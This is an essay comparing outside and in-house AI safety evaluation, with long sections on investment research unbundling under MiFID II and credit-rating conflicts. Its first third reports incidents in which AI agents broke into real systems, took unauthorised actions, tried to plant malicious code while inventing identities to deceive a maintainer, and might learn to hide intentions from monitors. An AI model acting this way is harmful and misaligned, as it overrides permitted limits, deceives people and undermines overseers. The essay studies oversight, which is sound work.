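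The objection about standards has held up better. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too soon. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and companies don't usually make claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute.

Self-assessment also remains normal in much of the world. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions on evaluation included self-assessment, while 30 allowed for an independent third party. Where independent assessors had a role, it was at certification rather than during development.

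### Finding faults and certifying results

This division makes sense because finding faults takes knowledge of the model, and a developer can act on what it finds without telling anyone. Certification is meant to persuade other people, who have to ask whether the developer would disclose a bad result.

Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault. The developer's test finds 90% of such faults, an outsider's finds 70%, and neither gives false alarms. If both always publish what they find, the chance of a fault after a clean result is 1.1% with the developer's test and 3.2% with the outsider's, so readers should prefer the developer's test.

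If the developer explains away half the faults it finds and releases those models unchanged, the chance of a fault after its clean result rises to 5.8%. Its clean result is then weaker evidence than the outsider's, even though its test is better. The two results are equally reassuring when the developer explains away about 22% of the faults it finds. Readers usually can't know that percentage, and an outsider that depends on the developer may also explain away some of the faults it finds.

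Developers' records on disclosure are mixed. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in its system cards.

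Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. It accepts that its word isn't enough, so it wants outsiders to see that information and publish their own conclusions.

### What outsiders have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a useful comparison because METR started from the company's own evidence. It first reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. An internal Anthropic team also reviewed the report.

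METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of abandoning them. Anthropic first said the pressure was negligible, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR listed three significant issues, down from six in an earlier draft, and agreed that the risk was low.

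Anthropic already had the relevant information, and METR's question led the company to look at it again. But METR was able to interview only one employee to check the company's answers, so it could have done little to stop a determined developer from misleading it.

In March 2026, METR reported mild misbehavior by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's own alignment assessment had not caught. Anthropic also told METR privately about problems with an experiment on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. The experiment had probably overstated the model's ability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* says these problems made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR again agreed with the company's overall conclusion.

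Inside knowledge didn't prevent basic mistakes in Anthropic's staff survey, which METR criticised in May. Anthropic had relied mainly on 16 employees' answers to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. On the most important question, the lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, which could mean almost zero or nearly even odds. Five people initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but warned that employees might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation. An outsider who knew about surveys could spot these problems without knowing much about the model.

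METR also helped uncover one of the break-ins by accident. Anthropic had found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Only Anthropic had the records for this larger search.

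The break-ins also show that outside testing can be dangerous. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, whose misconfigured environment gave Claude access to the open internet.

UK AISI found that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. Anthropic already knew about the underlying tendencies, but the tests showed how far the model might take them. The tests also created some of the danger they revealed, because UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

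eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic later tested a newer model, Mythos 5.1, in simulations and found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the newer model from UK pre-release testing, so the organisation that had exposed the problem could not check the fix.

Outsiders may be most useful when the developer's conduct is in question. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own account. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what was already known and barely examined the company's decisions or safety culture, and he found the outsiders' account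 far more revealing. This is one reader's opinion, but employees have an obvious reason to soften criticism of their managers.

Other reviews add much less. Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review, for which they saw only Anthropic's own report, as "relatively lightweight".

### When an outside test is worth its cost

A supporter of in-house testing would judge outside evaluators by whether they find serious faults the developer missed, and whether they find more of them than the developer would by spending the same money on its own staff. METR's reviews do only moderately well by this standard. They corrected some of Anthropic's evidence, but none overturned its conclusion that catastrophic risk was low.

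Supporters of outside testing would count those corrections as a success, because readers can now trust the conclusion more. They would also credit outside testing when developers avoid faults because they know someone will check. Nobody can list faults that never happened, so a run of clean reviews could mean either that outside testing is useless or that it is working.

Both sides could instead ask how often outside tests change decisions. A $4 million test is worth its cost if it has at least a 1% chance of preventing a $400 million loss that in-house testing would have allowed, so the dispute would then be about whether the chance is that high.

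Researchers could help settle this by planting hidden faults in several models and giving an in-house team and an outside team the same time, money and access to find them. Anthropic has already had human and AI auditors look for planted behavior, but METR thought the behavior was too easy to trigger for anyone to learn much about subtler faults from the results. If an independent body planted faults that were harder to find and kept the list, it could also see which ones each team found but left out of its report.

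## Do bundled assessments drive out independent ones? Evidence from investment research

Investment research offers some evidence on whether outside testers would stay in business. An experiment with planted faults could only compare their skill with that of in-house testers. For decades, banks gave fund managers reports on companies and their shares without charging separately for them, while independent firms tried to sell similar reports. The European Union made banks charge separately for research in 2018, but both the EU and the UK have since relaxed the rule.

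### How research came to look free

Fund managers invest other people's savings and pay brokers a commission to buy and sell shares. Many of these brokers belong to large banks. The *UK Investment Research Review* (Kent, 2023), a report for the British government, describes how brokers used to charge more than a trade cost and spend the difference on benefits for the fund manager, mostly research.

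Suppose a manager buys £10 million of shares for a pension fund. Carrying out the trade costs £5,000, but the bank charges £15,000 and also sends the manager its analysts' research. The whole £15,000 comes out of the pension fund. An independent firm with no trading desk offers equally good research for £10,000. If the manager pays for it directly, the money comes out of the manager's own profit. A sensible manager would buy the independent research only if it was worth £10,000 more than what the bank had already supplied.

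Savers still paid for the "free" research, and may have paid too much. *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which large investors paid extra for bundled trades and received research that was probably worth less than the extra they paid. Regulators also worried that managers would send trades to the bank with the most useful research instead of the one that traded best for their clients.

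Independent firms did have one way to get a share of this money, through commission sharing agreements. Under these agreements, a broker sets aside part of its commission, and the manager tells the broker which research firms to pay from it. An independent firm could then compete with the banks for this money, provided the manager was willing to direct some to it.

### What the EU changed in January 2018

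The EU's revised Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, known as MiFID II, took effect on 3 January 2018. The UK, then still a member, adopted it too. The new rules on research had three main parts:

1. A fund manager could no longer accept research from a broker as a free extra, apart from minor items such as a short trial.
2. The manager had to pay for research from its own money or from a research payment account, which clients fund through a separate charge that they can see.
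3. A broker had to price trading separately, and what a client paid for trades could not influence the price of research.

The rules set no minimum price for research, so a bank that had given its reports away could comply by charging very little for them.

Most managers decided to pay for research themselves. Kent reports that the industry found the payment accounts needlessly complex and rarely used them. Spending their own money changed managers' incentives more than the new explicit prices did, because they had previously paid for research with clients' money.

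### Smaller budgets and cheap research

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed 40 fund managers and similar firms, visited ten firms, and met five independent research providers between July 2018 and March 2019. According to the FCA's *Implementing MiFID II*, managers had cut their budgets for outside research on shares by about 20% to 30%. Investors in UK-managed share portfolios saved around £70 million in the first half of 2018 compared with a year earlier.

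Managers told the FCA that they could still get the research they needed. They had a reason to say this, because they had just cut their own costs, but the FCA also checked how many analysts followed smaller British companies and found little change.

Research became cheaper in Europe than elsewhere. A-Team Insight's *Research Payments Dip in Europe and UK, Finds New Study* gives average payments of $25,000 in Europe and $31,000 in the UK, compared with $42,500 in North America. These averages don't adjust for how much research each payment bought. American clients may also have taken on some of the cost. Fang and colleagues cite press reports that these clients feared they were now subsidising research for European ones.

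Independent firms blamed the banks for the low prices, telling the FCA that large banks were cross-subsidising research and making it hard to compete. Russell Napier, who co-founded a marketplace for independent research, complained that the largest brokers used "peppercorn pricing", charging almost nothing for research to keep clients for their other services (Sheen, in *Call for FCA to act now on MiFID II 'peppercorn pricing'*). In a 2018 survey by Euro IRP, the independent firms' trade association, 80% of members wanted urgent action on pricing. The association mainly blamed the banks' subsidies, not the regulators, according to Markets Media's *Independent Research Providers Call for MiFID II Changes*.

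Zoeb Sachee, who ran euro government-bond trading at Citi, gave much the same explanation for the low prices. He said banks kept research cheap because they wanted it to be part of their relationship with fund managers. Markets Media's *ESMA Should Stop Free FICC Research*, which quotes him, also reports that eight banks were giving some research away. The rules allowed this if a bank distributed the research widely enough.

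But cheap research from banks had not yet ruined the independents. Integrity Research's *European Independents Renew Call for Regulatory Intervention*, which describes the same 2018 survey, reports that MiFID II's effects had been fairly modest and that small research firms, including members who complained of predatory pricing, were generally optimistic about their prospects.

### How regulators answered

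The FCA accepted that "loss leading" prices could drive out competitors and reduce choice in the medium term. It also thought that lower prices could be good for customers and that a bank might reasonably charge little for written reports and much more for conversations with its analysts. It followed up with some banks about their pricing and promised more work within two years, but it set no minimum price.

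Sending a written report to one more client costs almost nothing, so even a very low price can cover that cost. A regulator that wanted to stop brokers selling research below cost would have had to decide how much of an analyst's salary each client should pay for. At least one broker told the FCA that it never charged less than its costs, so that nobody could treat its research as an inducement to trade. The FCA didn't require other brokers to do the same.

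The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, told banks to document how they set their prices. A critic quoted by Markets Media expected this to achieve little, because banks could justify almost any price for written research if they charged heavily for personal service.

The new rules also caused independent firms a problem unrelated to the banks' prices. Some managers refused all free trials and marketing from new research firms because they feared accepting an improper benefit. Independent firms had asked for protection from competitors' free research, but Britain later relaxed its rules to let managers accept free research from independent providers. Euro IRP said in 2025 that the change had done little to increase the use of independent research, and that some managers took long free trials with no intention of subscribing.

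### Fewer analysts, better forecasts

Most academic studies of MiFID II measure coverage, the number of analysts who publish forecasts about a company. They mainly use difference-in-differences. For example, if coverage fell by 0.6 analysts per company in Europe and by 0.2 in North America, researchers would attribute the extra 0.4 to the new rules. This works only if coverage would have changed by the same amount in both places without the rules.

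Fang and colleagues compared companies in 30 European countries with American and Canadian ones from 2015 to early 2019. The average European company lost 0.44 analysts relative to the North American ones, about 6% of the 7.19 it had before. Between 2017 and 2018, 238 European companies lost all their analyst coverage, while 2,904 kept some.

The remaining analysts did better work. Their earnings forecasts became more accurate, and share prices moved more when they issued recommendations. Fang and colleagues looked only at analysts who covered the same company before and after the change, so the improvement can't have come simply from weak analysts leaving. The share price result is less secure because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers matched similar companies and analysts.

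Guo and Mota (2021), in *Should information be sold separately?*, also found fewer analysts and smaller forecast errors. An earlier version of their study compared European and American companies from 2014 to 2018. Coverage fell by 7.67% and forecast errors by 18.02%, according to the figures they give in IR Impact's *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality*. They attribute the improvement to competition. Managers who had to pay for research became choosier, and analysts with poor forecasting records were more likely to leave.

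Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019), in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, estimated that coverage fell by about 10% relative to the United States. The remaining analysts followed fewer companies and wrote more detailed forecasts, and competition made those forecasts more accurate. But competition also gave analysts a reason to please the companies they covered, which were also their sources, and they seemed keener to do so. They made more "buy" recommendations and set earnings forecasts that were easier to beat, both of which earlier research had linked to better access to managers.

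| Study | What it compared | Change in coverage | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Europe with the US and Canada, 2015 to early 2019 | Down about 6% | Lost more than others |
| Guo and Mota, early version | EU with the US, 2014 to 2018 | Down 7.67% | Almost unchanged; large companies down 10.74% |
| Lang and colleagues, 2019 draft | EU with the US, 2015 to 2018 | Down about 10% | No evidence of a loss |
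| Fu and colleagues | London's Main Market with its junior market, 2015 to 2020 | Main Market down about 12% | Junior market up 6.3% |

### Did small companies lose out?

The studies' results differ most for small companies. Fang and colleagues found that small companies lost more coverage than large ones, while the other two international studies found that large companies lost more.

Fang and colleagues' definition of a small company may explain part of the disagreement. They ranked companies by how their size compared with what their number of analysts would predict, then counted the bottom third as small. These "small" companies therefore tended to have many analysts for their size. Lang and colleagues found that, among companies of similar size, those with more analysts lost more coverage, so the two studies' findings may partly concern the same companies.

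That can't be the whole explanation, because the 238 companies that lost all their analysts were also smaller by the ordinary measure. A company with one analyst can lose all its coverage when that person changes jobs, whereas a company with 20 would still have 19. Average coverage for small companies could stay nearly the same even if some of them lost all their analysts.

*Research unbundling and market liquidity* (Fu, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) looked at 1,132 companies listed in London. On the Main Market, where most large British companies list their shares, average coverage fell from 9.1 analysts per company to 8.0. On AIM, the market for smaller companies, it rose by 6.3% from about 1.5 analysts, and forecasts became much more accurate.

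Every AIM company must keep a nominated adviser, a firm that guides it through the market's rules. About three quarters of AIM companies use the same firm as their broker, and these firms often publish research on their clients. Research on AIM companies held up best during the wider decline. Fu and colleagues think this was partly because of these relationships and partly because analysts moved there from the crowded market for research on large companies.

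### Whether investors ended up better informed

More accurate forecasts don't necessarily make up for having fewer of them. In the 2019 draft, Lang and colleagues concluded that investors knew less overall. More news came as a surprise when companies announced their earnings, and the gap between the prices for buying and selling a share widened, which often happens when traders fear that others know more than they do. Fang and colleagues also found that shares became harder to trade, but warned that other causes could explain this.

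Some of the expertise moved out of public view. In the 2023 version of their study, Lang and colleagues report that more accurate and experienced analysts were more likely to leave the banks for fund managers, who keep their research private. This seems to conflict with Guo and Mota's finding that inaccurate analysts dropped out, but both could be true if banks dismissed their weakest analysts while fund managers hired away some of the best.

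*The Effects of MiFID II on Voluntary Disclosure* finds that European companies filled some of the gap by publishing more guidance about their future earnings, which reduced the harm to trading. This guidance can be useful, but it comes from the companies that investors are trying to judge.

These studies don't show whether free research had been driving out independent firms, because they count analysts and not the firms that closed or never opened. After free research ended, total spending fell, and Euromoney's *Price of research set to rise for asset managers* reports that managers gave a growing share of what remained to a few large investment banks. By the first half of 2025, ten brokers had about 55% of research budgets, according to The TRADE's *Buy-side AUM growth not equating to higher research budgets, report reveals*. Large banks had raised their prices by an average of 1.5%, while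 brokers that specialise in research had cut theirs by 0.5%. These changes suggest that free research was not the independents' main problem, since ending it should otherwise have helped them grow.

However, banks could still subsidise their research after unbundling, so it was an imperfect test. It does show that pricing research separately isn't enough to create a market in which independent firms can compete.

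### Britain and the EU change course

Kent's 2023 review found that British investment research had been declining since well before 2018. Large investors had moved money out of British shares, and trading commissions had fallen, so there was less money for research. But Kent concluded that MiFID II had worsened the decline by pushing managers to pay for research from their own profits, because they could cut that spending further in a bad year. Many people believed, though others disputed, that banks had replaced experienced analysts with junior ones who each covered more companies.

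Kent recommended letting managers pay for research themselves, charge clients separately, or combine the cost with trading commissions. The FCA allowed combined payments from 1 August 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *UK FCA Adopts ‘Joint Payment’ Option Allowing Bundling of Payments for Research* (2024). It extended the option to pooled investment funds in May 2025.

Under the new arrangement, clients can again pay for research through trading, but the cost should no longer be hidden. A manager must have a written policy, identify the research charge separately, and assess each year whether the research was worth the money (Ropes & Gray's *FCA extends investment research payment optionality to fund managers*).

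The EU made a similar change in its Listing Act, a set of reforms adopted in 2024 to make its stock markets more attractive. The EU already allowed combined payments for research on companies worth less than €1 billion. The Act extended this to companies of any size, and member states had to apply the change from June 2026.

Euro IRP (2025), which represents independent research firms, supported the return of bundling when ESMA consulted on the details. It wanted managers to use commission sharing agreements, which it thought would open the market to new firms better than research payment accounts had. A manager spending clients' money is likely to have a larger budget, and independent firms can compete for that budget if the manager may spend it with any provider.

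Euro IRP attached the conditions that the money be available to every research firm, including those without trading desks, and that the bank handling the trades get no special advantage. It also wanted managers to disclose how much they spent on independent research and how much on research from banks and brokers. Seven years after MiFID II began, it still complained that subsidies let banks "sell research below cost". Independent firms seem to have been hurt at least as much by losing customers' budgets as by competing with cheap research.

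It is too early to tell whether they will benefit. In a survey described in The TRADE's *Buy-side will move increasingly to client-funded research in 2026, report reveals*, 73% of European managers felt at a disadvantage to American competitors, who never had to unbundle. Yet the magazine IPE reported in 2026 that few had gone back to charging clients, because each was nervous about moving first. According to an April 2026 survey published by Mondo Visione, a financial news service, the change was expected to begin in earnest in the second half of the year. By July, managers were mostly discussing how to run client-funded research, according to S&P Global's *Joint Payments and the Future of Research Funding* (2026).

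### When American banks had to buy independent research

The United States had earlier tried a more direct remedy for a different conflict of interest. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, analysts at investment banks recommended shares in companies whose business their employers wanted to win. In April 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle the resulting cases, and two more joined later. The settlement also required the banks to separate their analysts from their investment bankers.

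Of the $1.4 billion, $432.5 million was for independent research over five years. Each bank had to offer its customers reports from at least three independent firms alongside its own. An independent consultant chose the firms, so a bank couldn't pick the ones that agreed with it.

The banks' spending on the research averaged $86.5 million a year, or a little under $9 million for each of the original ten banks. Regulators required the banks to provide the research whether or not customers read it, so the spending doesn't show how much investors wanted it.

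Independent research was better than the banks' in only some respects. In 2007, the finance researchers Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy and Brett Trueman compared recommendations that banks and independent firms made between 1996 and mid-2003. The shares that independent firms told investors to buy did almost 8 percentage points a year better than the banks' choices, but the banks' advice to hold or sell was better by about 4.5 points. One would expect this if the banks' analysts were skilled but under pressure to recommend too many shares. The comparison covers the years before the settlement money was paid, so it can't show whether the research the banks later bought was any good.

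The requirement that the banks buy independent research ended in July 2009. Morningstar, one of the main suppliers, afterwards reported lower revenue from its research on shares. Morningstar, at least, had not gained enough voluntary buyers during five years of guaranteed sales to make up for the loss.

### Where AI testing is similar

A rule that made AI developers charge separately for safety tests would probably do little to help independent evaluators. A developer could charge deployers $100 for a test that cost $20,000 and recover the rest from model fees. To stop this, a regulator would have to set a minimum price or inspect the developer's costs. The FCA and ESMA chose not to do either for banks.

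Deployers might also cut their spending once they saw the price, as fund managers did. If the hypothetical evaluator with 100 customers lost a quarter of them, its break-even price would rise from $60,000 to about $73,000. Some deployers would hire their own testers and keep the findings private, as fund managers do with their analysts' research.

The AI equivalent of a commission sharing agreement would be a testing allowance, included in the price of a model, that a deployer could spend with any evaluator. The developer's own test would no longer look free, because a deployer who chose it would be spending allowance money that could have paid for an outside test.

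The American settlement more closely resembles a law that requires developers to hire outside auditors. Illinois's audit requirement has no planned end date, so its auditors won't face the sudden loss of customers that research firms faced in 2009, though they would be vulnerable to one if a later legislature repealed the requirement.

### Where AI testing is different

Fund managers can check analysts' forecasts against a company's actual earnings within months. Guo and Mota's explanation for the better forecasts depends on this, because buyers can reward good analysts only if they can tell them from bad ones. Buyers of safety evaluations usually can't tell good evaluators from bad ones, so competition may do less to improve the evaluations.

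A fund manager also has no reason to want flattering research, because an analyst who hides a company's problems can cost the manager money. A deployer is in a similar position when it pays for a test of a model it might use. A developer hiring an evaluator may prefer a lenient one, so the evidence from MiFID II is a better guide to what deployers will do than to what developers will do.

An analyst can write about a company that refuses to speak to them, because listed companies have to publish their accounts. Evaluators of unreleased models depend on the developer for access, so they could face stronger pressure to flatter than the analysts Lang and colleagues studied.

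AIM is the closest match to a market in which the law makes companies hire their own assessors. Coverage grew there while it shrank elsewhere, which suggests that such a requirement can keep assessors in business. The advisers' earnings forecasts also became more accurate, but forecasting a client's earnings accurately is a much easier test of independence than telling investors not to buy its shares.

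## Does payment by the assessed company bias the result? Evidence from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies face a harder test of independence than AIM's advisers do. They have to warn investors when a borrower may not repay, but since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid for the rating. Researchers can check whether payment by borrowers has made ratings more favorable by comparing the ratings with later defaults.

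### Why borrowers came to pay

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. On S&P's scale, AAA is the best rating and D means default, and plus and minus signs divide most categories into smaller steps called notches. Ratings of BBB− and above count as investment grade. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that many pension funds are not allowed to buy bonds rated below investment grade, so a company that drops one notch from BBB− can lose many of its lenders.

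John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book on railroad bonds. The ratings had no legal force and mostly reflected public information, but they moved prices. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that yields rose on bonds that Moody rated lower than the market had. For about 60 years, agencies earned their money from investors who bought their publications.

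That business depended on customers not sharing what they had bought. Becker and Milbourn cite the economist Lawrence White's observation that agencies switched to charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, just as cheap photocopying spread. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974. The timing doesn't prove that copying caused the switch, because the Penn Central railroad's default in 1970 had also frightened lenders and given other borrowers a reason to pay for ratings that would reassure those lenders.

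AI evaluators who publish their findings can't charge readers either. When the bond issuer pays for the rating, free copies are no longer a problem, because the issuer wants as many investors as possible to see a good rating. But the issuer prefers a high rating to an accurate one. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond. If a slightly better rating cut the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, the company would save $500,000 a year, more than twice the fee.

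### Shopping for the best rating

A company can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest, by asking several agencies for an opinion and publishing only the most favorable one. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this in 2009.

Suppose each agency rates a bond correctly half the time, one notch too high a quarter of the time, and one notch too low a quarter of the time, and that the agencies make their mistakes independently. Each agency is right on average, but if the company asks more than one and publishes only the highest rating, the published rating is too high on average.

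| Agencies asked | Published rating too high | Published rating too low | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | None |
| 2 | 44% | 6% | 0.38 notches too high |
| 3 | 58% | 2% | 0.56 notches too high |
| 5 | 76% | 0.1% | 0.76 notches too high |

An investor who sees one rating and assumes the company asked only one agency will charge too little interest. If the investor knew that the company had asked three, they could subtract 0.56 notches from the rating.

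If the agencies' mistakes were two notches instead of one, the average errors would double. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore expected shopping to be worst for complicated assets, where honest agencies disagree most. Honest AI evaluators can also disagree widely. METR's own estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. A developer that wanted its model to look less dangerous could choose an evaluator whose usual method gave the lower figure.

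Ratings shopping works only if the company can keep the rejected opinions private. S&P and Moody's rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, because companies publish their accounts. Sellers of structured products, such as securities backed by thousands of home loans, could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding data about the loans. Developers can likewise prevent an unwanted evaluation of an unreleased model by withholding access to it.

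### Lowering the standard to keep a client

An agency might also give a better rating than it believes the borrower deserves. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled this in 2012. In simplified form, their agency inflates a rating when:

fee > chance of exposure × future profits at risk

For example, an agency might earn $1 million by inflating a rating, but face a 5% chance that a default exposes it and it loses future profits worth $30 million. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so the agency stays honest. If a new competitor halves those future profits, the expected loss falls to $750,000 and inflating the rating becomes worthwhile. A boom can have the same effect, because fewer borrowers default and an inflated rating is less likely to be exposed.

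The model also predicts more inflation when more investors take ratings at face value. Requiring every agency to publish its opinion would end shopping but not this kind of inflation, because the agency has changed the opinion itself.

### When S&P changed who paid

For four years in the early 1970s, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, then rose until the difference disappeared.

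The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods probably wouldn't produce that pattern.

The comparison can't show which ratings were more accurate, because S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying. It also rests on one agency's decision half a century ago.

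### Where the fees were largest

Structured products became Moody's largest source of revenue between 2000 and 2008, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. They also performed far worse than other debt with the same rating. Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011) describes a study of Moody's ratings over 30 years. Among securities rated A, no government bonds defaulted, compared with 1.8% of corporate bonds and 27.2% of structured products.

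The gap may mean that agencies rated their best customers more generously, but an honest agency that misjudged the American housing market would have made many of the same mistakes. The US Department of Justice sued S&P, claiming that business relationships had influenced its ratings, and S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion.

The agencies maintained that the problem was limited to complex securities. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested this with ordinary company loans whose interest rates depend on the borrower's credit rating. Under a $2.25 billion credit agreement that Disney signed in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year.

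Agencies were less likely to downgrade a company when the downgrade would cost it more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade each quarter fell by 0.67 percentage points, from about 2.6% to 1.9%. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. Ratings shopping can't easily explain it, because Herpfer and Maturana followed the same agency and company over time, after the company had chosen both the agency and the loan. The effect also doesn't seem to come from companies hiding bad news, since agencies behaved the same way after a very public collapse in commodity prices.

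The banks that made these loans seem to have known about the bias, because they charged more interest when downgrades were costlier. They also sold such loans sooner, to funds that demanded less extra interest. The bias stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016, through the financial crisis and the start of the settlements.

### Two kinds of competitor

Whether more competition reduces the bias may depend on who pays the new competitor. Fitch, which also charges issuers, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn compared industries and found that where Fitch's share grew more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those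 it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict. They found that predictions based on company accounts worked no worse in the industries where Fitch had grown. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for other unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence from government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, another competitor, gained share.

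Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, seems to have had a better influence. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, Xia (2014) studied companies that S&P already rated when Egan-Jones began to cover them, 588 in all between 1999 and 2011, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the paper (2014). After Egan-Jones began its coverage, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to a statistical estimate of each company's default risk. S&P seems to have reacted only when Egan-Jones gave a lower rating than S&P's own, as one would expect if S&P feared looking too generous.

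*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which is paid by its subscribers. The study used accuracy ratios, which measure how well an agency places the companies that later default at the bottom of its ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Rapid Ratings ranked companies more accurately and spotted trouble sooner. Moody's was slower even after the researchers accounted for its efforts to avoid frequent rating changes.

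Charging investors doesn't guarantee better ratings, however. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. One possible reason, based on Xia's results, is that competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's ratings. Investors can also want a particular rating, for example when they already own the bonds. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports evidence that clients' positions bias investor-paid ratings, although less so when the rated company has more sophisticated investors. A deployer that has already built a product on an AI model might put similar pressure on an evaluator.

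The most useful of these results for AI is that a rating agency with different customers could improve the work of an established one. An evaluator that relies on donors, such as METR, could have the same effect on evaluators that developers pay, if it can examine the same models and publish less flattering results. Adding another developer-paid evaluator might not help, or might give developers another place to seek a favorable result.

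### Agencies that also sell advice

Rating agencies sell issuers other services, such as help managing risk or an estimate of how a merger would affect their rating. Since 2010, India has required agencies to disclose which issuers buy these services and how much of their fees they account for. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used the disclosures to compare different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year.

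An agency that sold other services to a company rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't. The difference was 0.7 to 0.9 notches for companies that another agency had placed just below an important threshold, such as investment grade. Companies that paid more for these services also tended to get higher ratings.

Companies that bought other services from an agency also defaulted more often than companies with the same rating that bought none, so their higher ratings don't seem to have been deserved. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that companies hired the agency that already thought best of them. The main comparison covers only companies rated by at least two agencies, which excludes about half the cases in which an agency sold other services.

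The rating agencies sold these advisory services through separate subsidiaries, but the bias still appeared. Accenture's Claude business could put similar pressure on its evaluators, even if the two groups never work together. Rating agencies have faced fewer limits than auditors on selling advice to the companies they assess.

### Whether reputation is enough

Rating agencies have long argued that they would lose more from a damaged reputation than they could gain by pleasing a client. In June 2007, shortly before its mortgage ratings collapsed, S&P still claimed that "reputation is more important than revenues", according to an analyst quoted by Becker and Milbourn.

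Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison concluded that rating agencies' concern for their reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. They studied ratings by Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002 and looked at how far bond prices had fallen before each downgrade, since an agency that was protecting its clients would tend to downgrade them late, after the market had noticed the problem. A small American study also found no clear link between rating fees and ratings, although Baghai and Becker warn that it may have had too little data to detect one.

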